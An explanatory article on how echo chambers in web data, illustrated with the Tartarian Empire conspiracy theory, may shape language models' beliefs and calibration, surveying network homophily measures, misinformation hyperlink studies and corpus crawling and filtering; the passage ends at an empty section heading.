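# How echo chambers in web training data affect what language models believe and how confident they are

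## Echo chambers, training corpora and calibration: the basic terms

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It gets most of its factual knowledge from web pages that its developers collect in bulk. Many of those pages come from groups whose members link to, quote and agree with one another, and who sometimes repeat a false claim that few people outside the group make. This repetition may change a model's answers or how confident it appears in them.

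The Tartarian Empire is a convenient example. Its believers hold that an advanced civilisation from Central Asia once spanned the globe and built the palaces of the old world's fairs, including San Francisco's Panama-Pacific International Exposition of 1915, before a catastrophe (often a "mud flood") buried it. Bloomberg CityLab's *The Tartarian Candidate* (2024) put the membership of Reddit's Tartaria forum at 51,000, six times the 2021 figure. The evidence contradicts the theory. According to the US National Park Service's *Legacy of the Panama-Pacific International Exposition*, more than 18 million people visited the fair, and its palaces were made of plaster, faux travertine and chicken wire, which the organisers sold off when it closed. The agency's brochure *Panama-Pacific International Exposition, 1915* adds that most had wood or steel frames, and that the builders chose wire and plaster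 because they were quick to put up and easy to remove.

A model that has learned from the forum, the Park Service and everything else should answer that the fair's own builders put up those palaces, and it should be close to certain. Another thousand forum posts should not change that confidence, because the posters know nothing about the buildings that earlier believers did not. The model should also be able to report what Tartarians think and continue one of their posts as a Tartarian would, since it would otherwise predict their text badly. A model can do both, but the worry is that being good at predicting Tartarian posts could make its own answer about the palaces worse.

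But a claim can be correct even if it rarely appears outside one group. Specialists in medieval coinage also cite mostly one another, and most of what they write appears nowhere else.

### Communities, bubbles and copies

In sociology, homophily is the principle that contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001). The same idea applies to websites if links are treated as contact. A community is a set of authors or sites more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network. Dentists' websites, for example, may form a community without sharing any false beliefs. Network measures can identify communities without analysing their text.

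Scholars disagree about what makes an echo chamber. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies of social media and identifies four ideas in use: homophily, the range of content people see, the habits of individual users, and the behaviour of groups towards outsiders. The existence of echo chambers was supported by 76 studies, while 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. Much of this difference varies with method. Studies of homophily in online networks tend to find echo chambers, while surveys that also cover newspapers and television tend not to. A broad definition is useful for training data because a corpus holds text and links but no record of what the writers read elsewhere. Under this definition, an echo chamber is a group whose members mostly meet claims they already accept, because they link to, follow or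 copy one another.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines echo chambers more narrowly. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) distinguishes groups that never hear outside voices from groups that have learned to distrust them. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant sources, perhaps by accident, and a member who finally meets the missing evidence has no particular reason to reject it. In an echo chamber, members discredit outsiders in advance. Exposure to outside evidence may then backfire, because a follower who has been told to expect denials will count each one as a successful prediction. The Tartaria theory has this feature, since a believer can dismiss a government page about chicken wire as something that a cabal hiding the empire would publish.

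According to Hartmann and colleagues, hardly any of the empirical studies use Nguyen's sense. It still matters for language models because the two kinds of group contribute different text to a corpus. A model that learns from the whole web gets the Park Service page whether or not Tartarians read it. But text from an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense contains attacks on outside sources as well as the claim itself, so a model could learn both.

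In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen also explains why repetition of a claim often shouldn't make us more confident in it. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows surer of the headline with each one. Disciples who repeat whatever their guru says likewise add no new evidence. A copy is a text whose author repeats a claim from an earlier text, in the same words or different ones, without gathering separate information. An independent report is one whose author gathered the information separately.

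A reader who counts copies of a report as independent evidence will be too confident in the claim it supports. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and an independent report of it is twice as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. Five independent reports double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. If four of the five are copies of the first, and would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

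Selection, like copying, can make opinions less independent. Nguyen imagines someone who picks trusted peers because they favour the Paleo diet, then becomes more confident in the diet because they all agree. Each peer may have reached the view alone, but the selection guaranteed the agreement. An online forum selects its members in much the same way, so removing every copied post would still leave a biased sample of opinion.

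### From web pages to a model's belief

Developers start building a web corpus with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. They strip out menus and code, discard pages that fail tests of language or quality, remove many duplicates, and mix in other sources such as books and software. They then cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure rewards accurate prediction of the text and contains no separate check on whether the text is true. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn the model into an assistant.

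Here, a model's belief means the answer it favours on a factual question across different wordings, with no claim about inner experience. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the term describes anything stable. They gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to prompts they had held back. For highly capable models, this number ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker models.

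All three areas call for judgement under uncertainty, so applying the result to remembered facts requires a further inference. The weakness of small models is also a problem, because these are the models researchers can most easily afford to train from scratch on altered corpora, and a single answer from one is poor evidence of a belief.

### Three ways to read confidence

Confidence is the probability a model gives to an answer, and researchers read it in three ways.

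Token probability comes straight from the model's output. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the letter the model picks, rescaled so that the probabilities of the available letters sum to one. For a free answer several tokens long, a common choice is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from getting low confidence scores just for being long.

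Measuring confidence by agreement among samples requires only the model's answers. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Jason Wei, Karina Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question 100 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "self-consistency" confidence more loosely, to mean the average confidence percentage the model states in the replies that agree, rather than the share of replies that agree.

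Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is the easiest measure of confidence to collect and often the least informative. Small instruction-tuned models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared confidence measures on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among samples and then stated percentages. They also found that instruction tuning made token probabilities and sample agreement match accuracy less well but improved the match for stated confidence, so a base model and the assistant built from it can differ in confidence for reasons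 unrelated to the corpus.

That ranking can reverse when only the prompt changes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed each model's answer and changed only the text before it when they measured its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which of token and stated confidence looked better calibrated. Neither prompt had anything to do with any community, so anyone who wants to show that a community's vocabulary raises a model's confidence has to compare its effect with that of other equally large changes of wording.

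### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

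ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N the number overall. The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, skips the bins. With p for the confidence in an answer, and y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1 / N) × sum over answers of (p − y)²

Zero is the best value for both. Take an invented model that answers five questions:

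| Question | Model's answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Host city of the 1915 Panama-Pacific fair? | San Francisco | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Who built the fair's palaces? | The Tartarian Empire | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Metal with the symbol Sn? | Tin | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Author of *Middlemarch*? | Charlotte Brontë | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

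Two of the three answers at 0.9 confidence are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.233. One of the two at 0.6 is right, so the gap is 0.1. The ECE is (3/5 × 0.233) + (2/5 × 0.1) = 0.18. The squared errors add up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 1.35/5 = 0.27, and the Tartarian answer accounts for 60% of it.

Suppose the model had instead given the same five answers with a confidence of 0.6 each. Three of the five are right, so its ECE would be zero, even though its confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly better than before but still far from perfect. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is informative. Published ECEs can also be very high. On one set of exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence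 and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Because both ECE and the Brier score average over all the questions in a test, a model can score well overall and still be badly wrong on the few that touch an echo chamber. This is a reason to measure calibration within groups of questions too.

### The hypothesis in testable form

A model's confidence in a claim, C(E, v, k, w), may depend on the independent evidence in the corpus (E), the amount of text a community contributes (v), the number of copies of the claim (k) and the wording of the prompt (w). If confidence depended only on the evidence, C would stay the same whenever E did. The hypothesis is that C changes with v, k or w even when E is fixed.

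The volume effect is the change in a model's confidence when a community supplies more of the training text. To isolate it, an experimenter would add Tartarian posts on other subjects while holding constant the number that attribute the 1915 palaces to the empire. The copying effect is the change in confidence when that claim appears more often but the total amount of Tartarian text stays the same. On the real web, the amount of text from a community and the number of times its claims appear usually rise together, so a correlation between a claim's popularity and a model's confidence can't separate the two effects.

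Measuring the wording effect requires no retraining. The experimenter asks one trained model who built the palaces, first in plain English and then in the forum's vocabulary of mud floods and old-world builders. The second question must not assert the forum's claim, because a model that only agrees with its user would then look like one that has absorbed the forum's beliefs.

Any of the three could change a model's confidence without changing its top answer. For example, a model might still credit the fair's builders while its confidence in that answer fell from 98% to 70%. A test that scored only right and wrong answers would miss the change.

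Holding E fixed is hard because widely repeated claims often have more evidence behind them as well. Invented claims avoid this problem because they have no evidence behind them. *Science vs Conspiracy* (Bessi, Coletto and colleagues, 2015) examined responses to 4,709 satirical posts on Italian Facebook, one of which made the invented claim that aircraft trails contained the active ingredient of Viagra. Regular users of conspiracy pages produced about four fifths of the likes and comments, but they also made up about three quarters of all the users the researchers had assigned to either the conspiracy or the science camp. Researchers can put similar made-up facts into training text, and any confidence a model then acquires in them must come from something other than evidence about the world.

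## How echo chambers are measured among people and websites

To measure an echo chamber, researchers usually start by drawing a network. Each person or website is a node, and a link joins two nodes when one follows, replies to or cites the other. The researchers then label the nodes, for instance by political leaning or record of accuracy, and calculate how often links join nodes with the same label.

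### Counting links within and between groups

Suppose a network has two groups, A and B, and that its links divide up like this:

| | To A | To B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| From B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Here 90% of links stay inside a group. The simplest summary is the external-internal index, which subtracts the share of links inside groups from the share between them:

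E-I index = external share − internal share = 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80

The index runs from −1, when no link crosses between groups, to +1, when every link does. Its weakness is that it doesn't adjust for the groups' sizes. If group A sent and received 95% of all links, and everyone linked at random, 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of links would still fall inside a group. The index would be −0.81, about the same as in the example, even though the network had no homophily.

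The physicist Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, avoids this problem with the assortativity coefficient, r, which subtracts what chance would produce:

r = (internal share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

The chance share is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of outgoing links times its share of incoming links. In the example it is (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.35 × 0.35) = 0.545, so r = (0.90 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.78. The value of r is 0 when links form without regard to group, 1 when every link stays within a group, and negative when links cross between groups more often than chance would produce. Few real networks reach 0.78. Newman calculates 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, and 0.586 for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their own regional conference. When the label is a number, r becomes the ordinary correlation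 between the values at the two ends of a link, which is 0.574 for the ages of married couples.

The top half of the fraction, 0.355 in the example, is called modularity. For any fixed grouping, assortativity is modularity divided by one minus the chance share (*Interior–Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics*, 2026). When nobody has labelled the nodes, a program can search for the grouping with the highest modularity. The most common program for this is the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in its own community, then moves each node into whichever neighbouring community raises modularity most. When no move raises modularity further, it treats each community as a single node and starts again.

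The Louvain algorithm finds communities in almost any network, including one with random links, and it uses no information about what the members think. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a community's members agree on anything.

### People on social platforms

Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, made that check on four platforms: Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated network whose users lean heavily to the right. Their data covered more than 100 million posts and interactions by over a million users. They gave each user a leaning between −1 and +1. On Facebook, this was the average position of the pages whose posts the user had liked, with anti-vaccine pages at +1 and pro-vaccine pages at −1. On the other three it was the average political rating of the news outlets the user had linked to.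 They then compared each user's leaning with that of the user's neighbours in the network:

neighbours' leaning = (1 / k) × sum of the leanings of the user's k neighbours

If people mostly deal with others who agree with them, a person's opinion score should rise with the scores of the people they deal with. This happened in discussions of vaccines on Facebook and abortion on Twitter. The communities that the Louvain algorithm found on those platforms together covered the whole range of opinion, but each consisted of users with similar views.

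Cinelli and colleagues also simulated how a message would spread, using a model of infectious disease. One user starts with the message, and everyone who has it passes it to neighbours with a fixed probability until they lose interest. The people it reached on Facebook and Twitter had about the same average leaning as the user who started it, while on Reddit and Gab their average leaning didn't depend on the starting user's.

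Reddit and Gab looked different in the neighbour comparison too. Users on each platform formed a single cluster, on the left in Reddit's politics forum and on the right on Gab. This could mean that the platforms have no echo chambers, or that each dataset came from inside a single one, and Cinelli and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Assortativity wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities, because if every node is in the same group, the chance share is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. A researcher who looked only at the Tartaria forum would have the same difficulty, since the measure needs some outsiders for comparison. The data were also limited, since Cinelli and colleagues could assign a leaning to only 15% of users in the Reddit forum and 13% on Gab, compared with all users on Facebook.

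Political leaning is a poor measure of accuracy, which matters more for training text. *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (2021) repeats the comparison between users and their neighbours, but scores users by how reliable their news sources are. It describes two segregated groups of very unequal size on Twitter. On Gab, users' neighbours leaned towards questionable sources whatever the users shared, and very few users favoured reliable outlets.

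### Why studies of people disagree

Hartmann and colleagues found in their review that network studies tend to detect echo chambers and surveys tend not to. Of the 129 studies they reviewed, 85 analysed data from the platforms themselves, as Cinelli and colleagues did. Another 20 were surveys, 17 of which asked about social media in general or about everything a person reads and watches.

Even within one platform, the result can depend on which kind of link between users is measured. One study in the review found separate communities among Catalan members of parliament when it mapped their relations on Twitter, but none when it mapped their retweets. Another found that reposting on the Chinese platform Weibo promoted polarisation, while commenting promoted consensus.

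Each method has its own bias. Platform data overrepresent heavy users with strong opinions, and only seven of the platform studies compared one site with another. Survey respondents struggle to recall what they have seen and tend to overstate how varied it was. Of the studies in the review, 54 concerned the United States, and American and British studies supported the hypothesis more often than those from Germany, France or the Netherlands. Hartmann and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, and they point out that journals may favour positive findings, so their tally of supportive studies may be too high.

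The strongest evidence against sealed-off echo chambers comes from studies of what people see. Dubois and Blank's survey, included in the review, found that people who used a wide range of media were unlikely to be in an echo chamber, and that people interested in politics were even less likely to be in one. Separate studies by Eady and colleagues and by Barberá and colleagues found considerable overlap between the most liberal and most conservative users they studied. Beam and colleagues found that people who got news from their Facebook feeds became less polarised over time.

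Most of this evidence is observational, but Nyhan and colleagues ran a large randomised experiment during the 2020 US presidential election that reduced how much content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. Such content was common in people's feeds, but reducing it had no measurable effect on how polarised their beliefs and attitudes were. So there is good evidence that people on some platforms cluster with those who agree with them, but much weaker evidence that clustering cuts them off from other views or makes them more extreme.

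For a training corpus, the clustering may matter more than exposure, because the exposure studies measure what people read and a corpus contains what they write. Someone who reads three newspapers a day but posts only about mud floods adds only text about mud floods to the corpus. The bias towards heavy users is also less of a problem here than in a study of public opinion, because heavy users write a large share of the text. The exposure studies do, however, give reason to doubt that members of these groups repeat false claims because they have never seen the evidence against them.

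### Links between websites

A web crawler collects pages and the hyperlinks between them, not records of who liked or followed whom. Studies of hyperlinks are therefore a better guide to the structure of a web corpus than studies of likes and follows.

Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*, compared 1,059 websites that fact-checkers and similar lists had identified as sources of misinformation with 1,059 popular sites that they had checked were trustworthy. They could reach 874 of the misinformation sites and 888 of the trustworthy ones. On the sites' front pages, 17.90% of the misinformation sites' links went to other misinformation sites, compared with 0.62% of the trustworthy sites' links. When they also followed those links and counted the links on the next pages, the share going to misinformation sites was between 9 and 10% starting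 from misinformation sites and about 1% starting from trustworthy ones.

Their front-page counts are enough to calculate assortativity for the links that joined two labelled sites:

| | To misinformation sites | To ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|
| From misinformation sites | 1,404 | 343 |
| From ordinary sites | 60 | 1,296 |

About 87% of these links stay within a group, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so r is roughly 0.74. The same calculation on the deeper crawl gives about 0.40. The drop matters for training data because a crawler collects far more than front pages. Both values exclude links to websites with neither label, which made up 78% of front-page links from the misinformation sites and 86% of those from the ordinary sites.

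The choice of ordinary sites probably exaggerates the contrast, because they include ESPN and Adobe, which have little reason to cite a conspiracy site whatever their standards. The news sites among them are a fairer comparison, and 1.10% of their links went to misinformation sites, still far below 17.90%.

The communities that Louvain found were more mixed. Sehgal and colleagues write that misinformation sites dominate the five largest, but their figures support this for only three, where such sites made up 82% to 89% of members. In the other two, they made up 47% and 38%.

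Some of the clustering also comes from shared ownership. Sehgal and colleagues found eight sites with names such as cancer.news and climate.news, nearly all of which linked to one another. One company owned all eight, and the deeper crawl found a network of 102 of its .news sites. Counting links makes this one publisher look like many publishers citing one another, but the sites' agreement on a claim is worth no more than a single report.

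In *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation*, Waissbluth and Farid (2022) studied 7,831 sites, including 2,435 that two rating services had classed as sources of disinformation. They described each site with three numbers: the share of its incoming links that came from disinformation sites, the share of its outgoing links that went to them, and the ratio of its incoming to outgoing links. A simple classifier using only these numbers classified 95.1% of sites correctly, compared with the 69% that would be correct if every site were labelled ordinary.

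A single company, Metric Media, controlled 36.1% of the disinformation sites. The sites imitated local newspapers, with similar layouts and stories, and many linked heavily to one another. Waissbluth and Farid retrained a fuller version of their classifier, which also used the sites' text, after keeping only one site from each such network. The share of disinformation sites it caught fell from 93.7% to 74.4%. They plausibly attribute the drop to having fewer and more varied examples, but the drop also suggests that the 93.7% figure depended heavily on near-identical sites.

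The two studies differ on how isolated misinformation sites are from ordinary ones. Sehgal and colleagues found that misinformation sites sent 4.37% of their front-page links to ordinary sites, while ordinary sites sent 13.45% of theirs to one another. Waissbluth and Farid, who used a much larger comparison group, found that both kinds of site linked to ordinary ones about equally often. Both studies found that ordinary sites rarely link to misinformation sites. The Washington Free Beacon, the disinformation site with the most incoming links, received links from 735 other disinformation sites and only 35 ordinary ones.

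This asymmetry means that a site's incoming links may say more about it than its outgoing ones. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, tested the idea on CC-News, a collection of news articles from Common Crawl, the non-profit whose crawls supply much of the text in pretraining corpora. From 103 million articles, they built a network of 17,057 English-language news sources with 909,354 links. They gave sources with a known good record a reward of +1, those with a known bad record −1, and the rest 0, and then spread these values along the links:

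score of s = reward of s + γ × sum over other sources t of (share of t's links that go to s × score of t)

The program repeats this calculation until the scores stop changing. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the influence of distant sources. In this version, a source's score rises when reliable sources link to it and falls when unreliable ones do. A second version uses outgoing links instead.

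Burdisso and colleagues tested both versions on 2,117 sources with known ratings, hiding a fifth of the ratings at a time. They used the F1 score, which is high when a method finds most members of a class with few false alarms, and averaged it over reliable and unreliable sources. The version using incoming links scored 75 out of 100, the version using outgoing links scored 62, and random guessing scored 47. Small values of γ worked best, so most of the useful information came from close neighbours.

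They also compared the incoming-link scores with ratings of 85 sites by journalists at the company NewsGuard. The rank correlation was 0.80, but it fell to 0.67 in a fairer test that withheld the rewards for those sites. PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, scores a page by how many others link to it and how well linked those pages are. It reached 0.54 without any information about reliability, so links predict reliability partly because they reflect prominence.

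However, both labels and links become outdated. In *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) mapped the links around 3,211 news sites and again found that reliable and unreliable sites fell largely into separate clusters. But more than half the sites on older, unmaintained lists of unreliable sources had gone offline. Others had changed addresses. For example, the owners of YourNewsWire moved it to NewsPunch after fact-checkers identified it as a source of misinformation. A corpus that draws on several years of crawls could contain the same publisher under both names, with only one of them on any list of unreliable sources.

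### Sites that the same people share

Two sites can also be grouped by shared audience, even if neither links to the other. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, looked for such pairs on the messaging app Telegram. They began with 24,658 English-language chats and the 6,106 rated news sites shared in them. Among the four fifths of sites they used for training, they linked any two that appeared in the same chats more often than the sites' popularity and the chats' activity would predict. This left 4,574 sites, each linked to 153 others on average.

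The assortativity of reliability in this network was 0.22. Keßler and colleagues shuffled the reliability scores among the sites 5,000 times and never got a value that high, so the clustering is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is weak. When they sorted sites into three reliability classes by averaging their neighbours' scores, they were right 38% of the time, against 36% for random guessing. One likely reason is that an average over 150 neighbours usually comes out near the middle. A neural network that learned how to use the links did better, reaching 63% when it also had the text of the articles, compared with 55% for a model that had only the text.

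The 0.22 isn't directly comparable with the 0.74 from the front-page hyperlinks. Keßler and colleagues used a continuous score and included many sites of middling quality, whereas the 0.74 comes from two groups that the researchers chose to be far apart. The links also differ because publishers usually choose the hyperlinks, while readers choose what to share, and the same readers may share both a newspaper and a conspiracy site. Readers' sharing affects a web corpus less directly, because Telegram chats are not ordinary web pages and a shared link adds no new article.

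### Hostile links and correct clusters

All these methods count a link the same way whether it expresses approval or contempt. For example, a fact-checker links to the article it is debunking, and a conspiracy site may link to a newspaper to accuse it of lying. Burdisso and colleagues weight links by how common they are, but don't account for tone.

Studies of people have this problem too. In *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of their work, the researchers say they inferred Facebook users' opinions from likes because comments and shares can have other purposes. But they built the network from comments, linking any two users who had commented on the same post, even if those users were insulting each other.

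Hostile links can make an echo chamber look more open than it is. Suppose the example at the start had 100 links, with 60 inside group A, 30 inside group B and 5 in each direction between them. Group A then publishes 20 attacks on group B, each with a link to its target. Assortativity falls from 0.78 to 0.48, even though relations between the groups have become worse. This especially affects measurements of echo chambers in Nguyen's sense, whose members spend much of their time discrediting outsiders. Sehgal and colleagues also expect some site owners to add decoy links to trustworthy sites so that their own sites look less like part of a misinformation network.

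A second limit is that agreement within a cluster does not show that its members are wrong. If groups A and B swapped names, r would still be 0.78. In the Facebook data from Cinelli and colleagues, supporters and opponents of vaccination both clustered together, and the supporters were right about the main question. Researchers in the hyperlink studies could tell reliable clusters from unreliable ones only because journalists and fact-checkers had already rated some of the sites. Those ratings apply to whole sites, and an unreliable site can still publish a true article. To find out whether a cluster has misled a language model about a particular claim, a researcher has to check the claim itself.

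## How much clustering remains after crawling and filtering

The hyperlink studies describe websites as a crawler finds them. A model trains on text from only some of those sites, after developers have removed the links, filtered the pages and shuffled them. Developers often discard more than 90% of what a crawl collects, so a community's share of the finished corpus can differ greatly from its share of the web.

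### Which sites the crawler visits

A crawler can't fetch every page, so it needs an order of priority. When Common Crawl (2017) released its first graph of the links between hosts (roughly, websites), it covered 385 million hosts and 2.5 billion links, and one of its uses was to rank hosts for the next crawls. The ranking relies on harmonic centrality, for which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives this formula:

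H(v) = sum over all other sites u of 1 / d(v, u)

Here d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and so on.

Under this formula, a community gains little from linking to itself. If the 102 .news sites that Sehgal and colleagues traced to one company all linked to one another, each would gain 101 points. A single link from a well-connected outside site that brought 10 million hosts within four steps would be worth at least 2.5 million points. Common Crawl also publishes PageRank scores, but warns that spammers can inflate them by creating many pages that link to one another. Unreliable news sites benefit from such schemes. In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) took a graph of 93.9 million domains and removed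 the sites that exist mainly to supply artificial links. The PageRank of unreliable news sites fell by 10%, and that of reliable ones by 2%. A crawl ordered by harmonic centrality should favour unreliable sites less than one ordered by PageRank.

Isolated communities are therefore at a disadvantage only if they have their own websites. A forum on a large platform shares the platform's rank. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) analysed a Common Crawl graph in which Facebook scored highest on a related measure, betweenness centrality, which counts how often a site lies on the shortest path between two others. A conspiracy group on Facebook would share that score even if no outsider had ever linked to it.

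Most of the web is poorly connected. The domain graph that Common Crawl (2026) built from its May, June and July crawls has 118.0 million domains and 2.8 billion links. About 63% of the domains have no outgoing links in the graph, and only 25% belong to the largest group in which every domain can be reached from every other by following links. Models may learn fewer facts if their training data neglects the poorly connected sites. Badoni and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on different selections from one corpus. Documents from the hosts with the lowest betweenness (how often a host lies on the shortest path of links between two others) raised the average score on tests of factual knowledge from 34.2% to 35.4%, while documents from the hosts with the highest lowered it to 33.9%. The differences are small, but they give no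 reason to think that the best-connected sites are the best source of facts.

### Sites that keep crawlers out

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a robots.txt file. Compliance is voluntary, though research from 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl do comply. Reputable publishers make this request much more often than unreliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources for accuracy and political bias. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away. For Common Crawl's crawler, the figures rose from 4.8% and 1.0% in September 2023 to 48.3% and 3.1% in May 2025.

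Suppose 100 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites each published the same amount of text, and Common Crawl obeyed these requests. About 52 reputable sites and 97 misinformation sites would remain, so misinformation sites would supply 65% of the text instead of 50%. The corpus could also lose an original newspaper report but keep copies of it from other sites.

The effect on real corpora is probably smaller than this. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data, and they found that some sites refuse to send pages to AI crawlers, whatever their robots.txt says. About a quarter of the sites in each group refused Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Developers can also use older crawls. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that more than 20% of the pre-2024 text in the corpus FineWeb-Edu came from domains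 that now block Common Crawl from those same pages. Some newspapers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licence but block others.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb, a filtered English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and scored sites by the proportion of registered Democrats and Republicans among the Twitter users who had shared them. OpenAI's crawler was disallowed by 18.5% of the sites with mixed audiences, but by only about 7% of those with strongly partisan ones. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, a relative increase of 12%. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, which don't fit those shares.

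Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that even the smaller increase may have causes other than blocking. The label is also loose, because it describes who shares a site rather than what the site publishes. The word pairs most typical of the "hyperpartisan left" text included "grants" with "NIH" (the US National Institutes of Health) and "student" with "Yale", so some of that text probably came from universities.

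### Language and quality filters

Language filters keep pages that a program recognises as, for example, English. They also tend to remove minority dialects, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The classifier detected it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational quality.

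That 200-fold difference could partly reflect other differences between the two corpora. C4, an older Common Crawl corpus, allows a better comparison because it exists both with and without filtering by a list of banned words. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply that this filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those their classifier had labelled as African American Language. However, the labels were unreliable. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half the documents, and many of the documents were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The example shows that a filter can remove much of a community's text without using any information about the community's links, although speakers of a dialect are not an echo chamber.

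Quality filters usually rely on a classifier trained on examples of good text, so what they keep depends on those examples. When the examples come from Wikipedia and from pages that Reddit users recommended, the filter tends to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, as the 2026 review notes. The classifier can also learn superficial features. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to get it into the corpus. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to score shorter texts higher. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), most of the text that other tools had flagged as harmful passed the quality filters.

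None of these filters checks whether a claim is true. A rambling thread about Tartaria would probably fail them, but an encyclopedia-style article about the empire might pass. Filters have let through similar material on other subjects. An early version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined Dolmino, a corpus that its developers had filtered for high quality. Its right-leaning sources included Conservapedia, a conservative Christian alternative to Wikipedia, and the Institute for Creation Research, which rejects evolution.

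This also makes it hard to tell from quality scores whether blocking has harmed a corpus. A score that rewards style could rise even as the most accurate newspapers withdrew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb text that scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. They also found that the share of FineWeb tokens from outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025.

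### What mixing and shuffling remove

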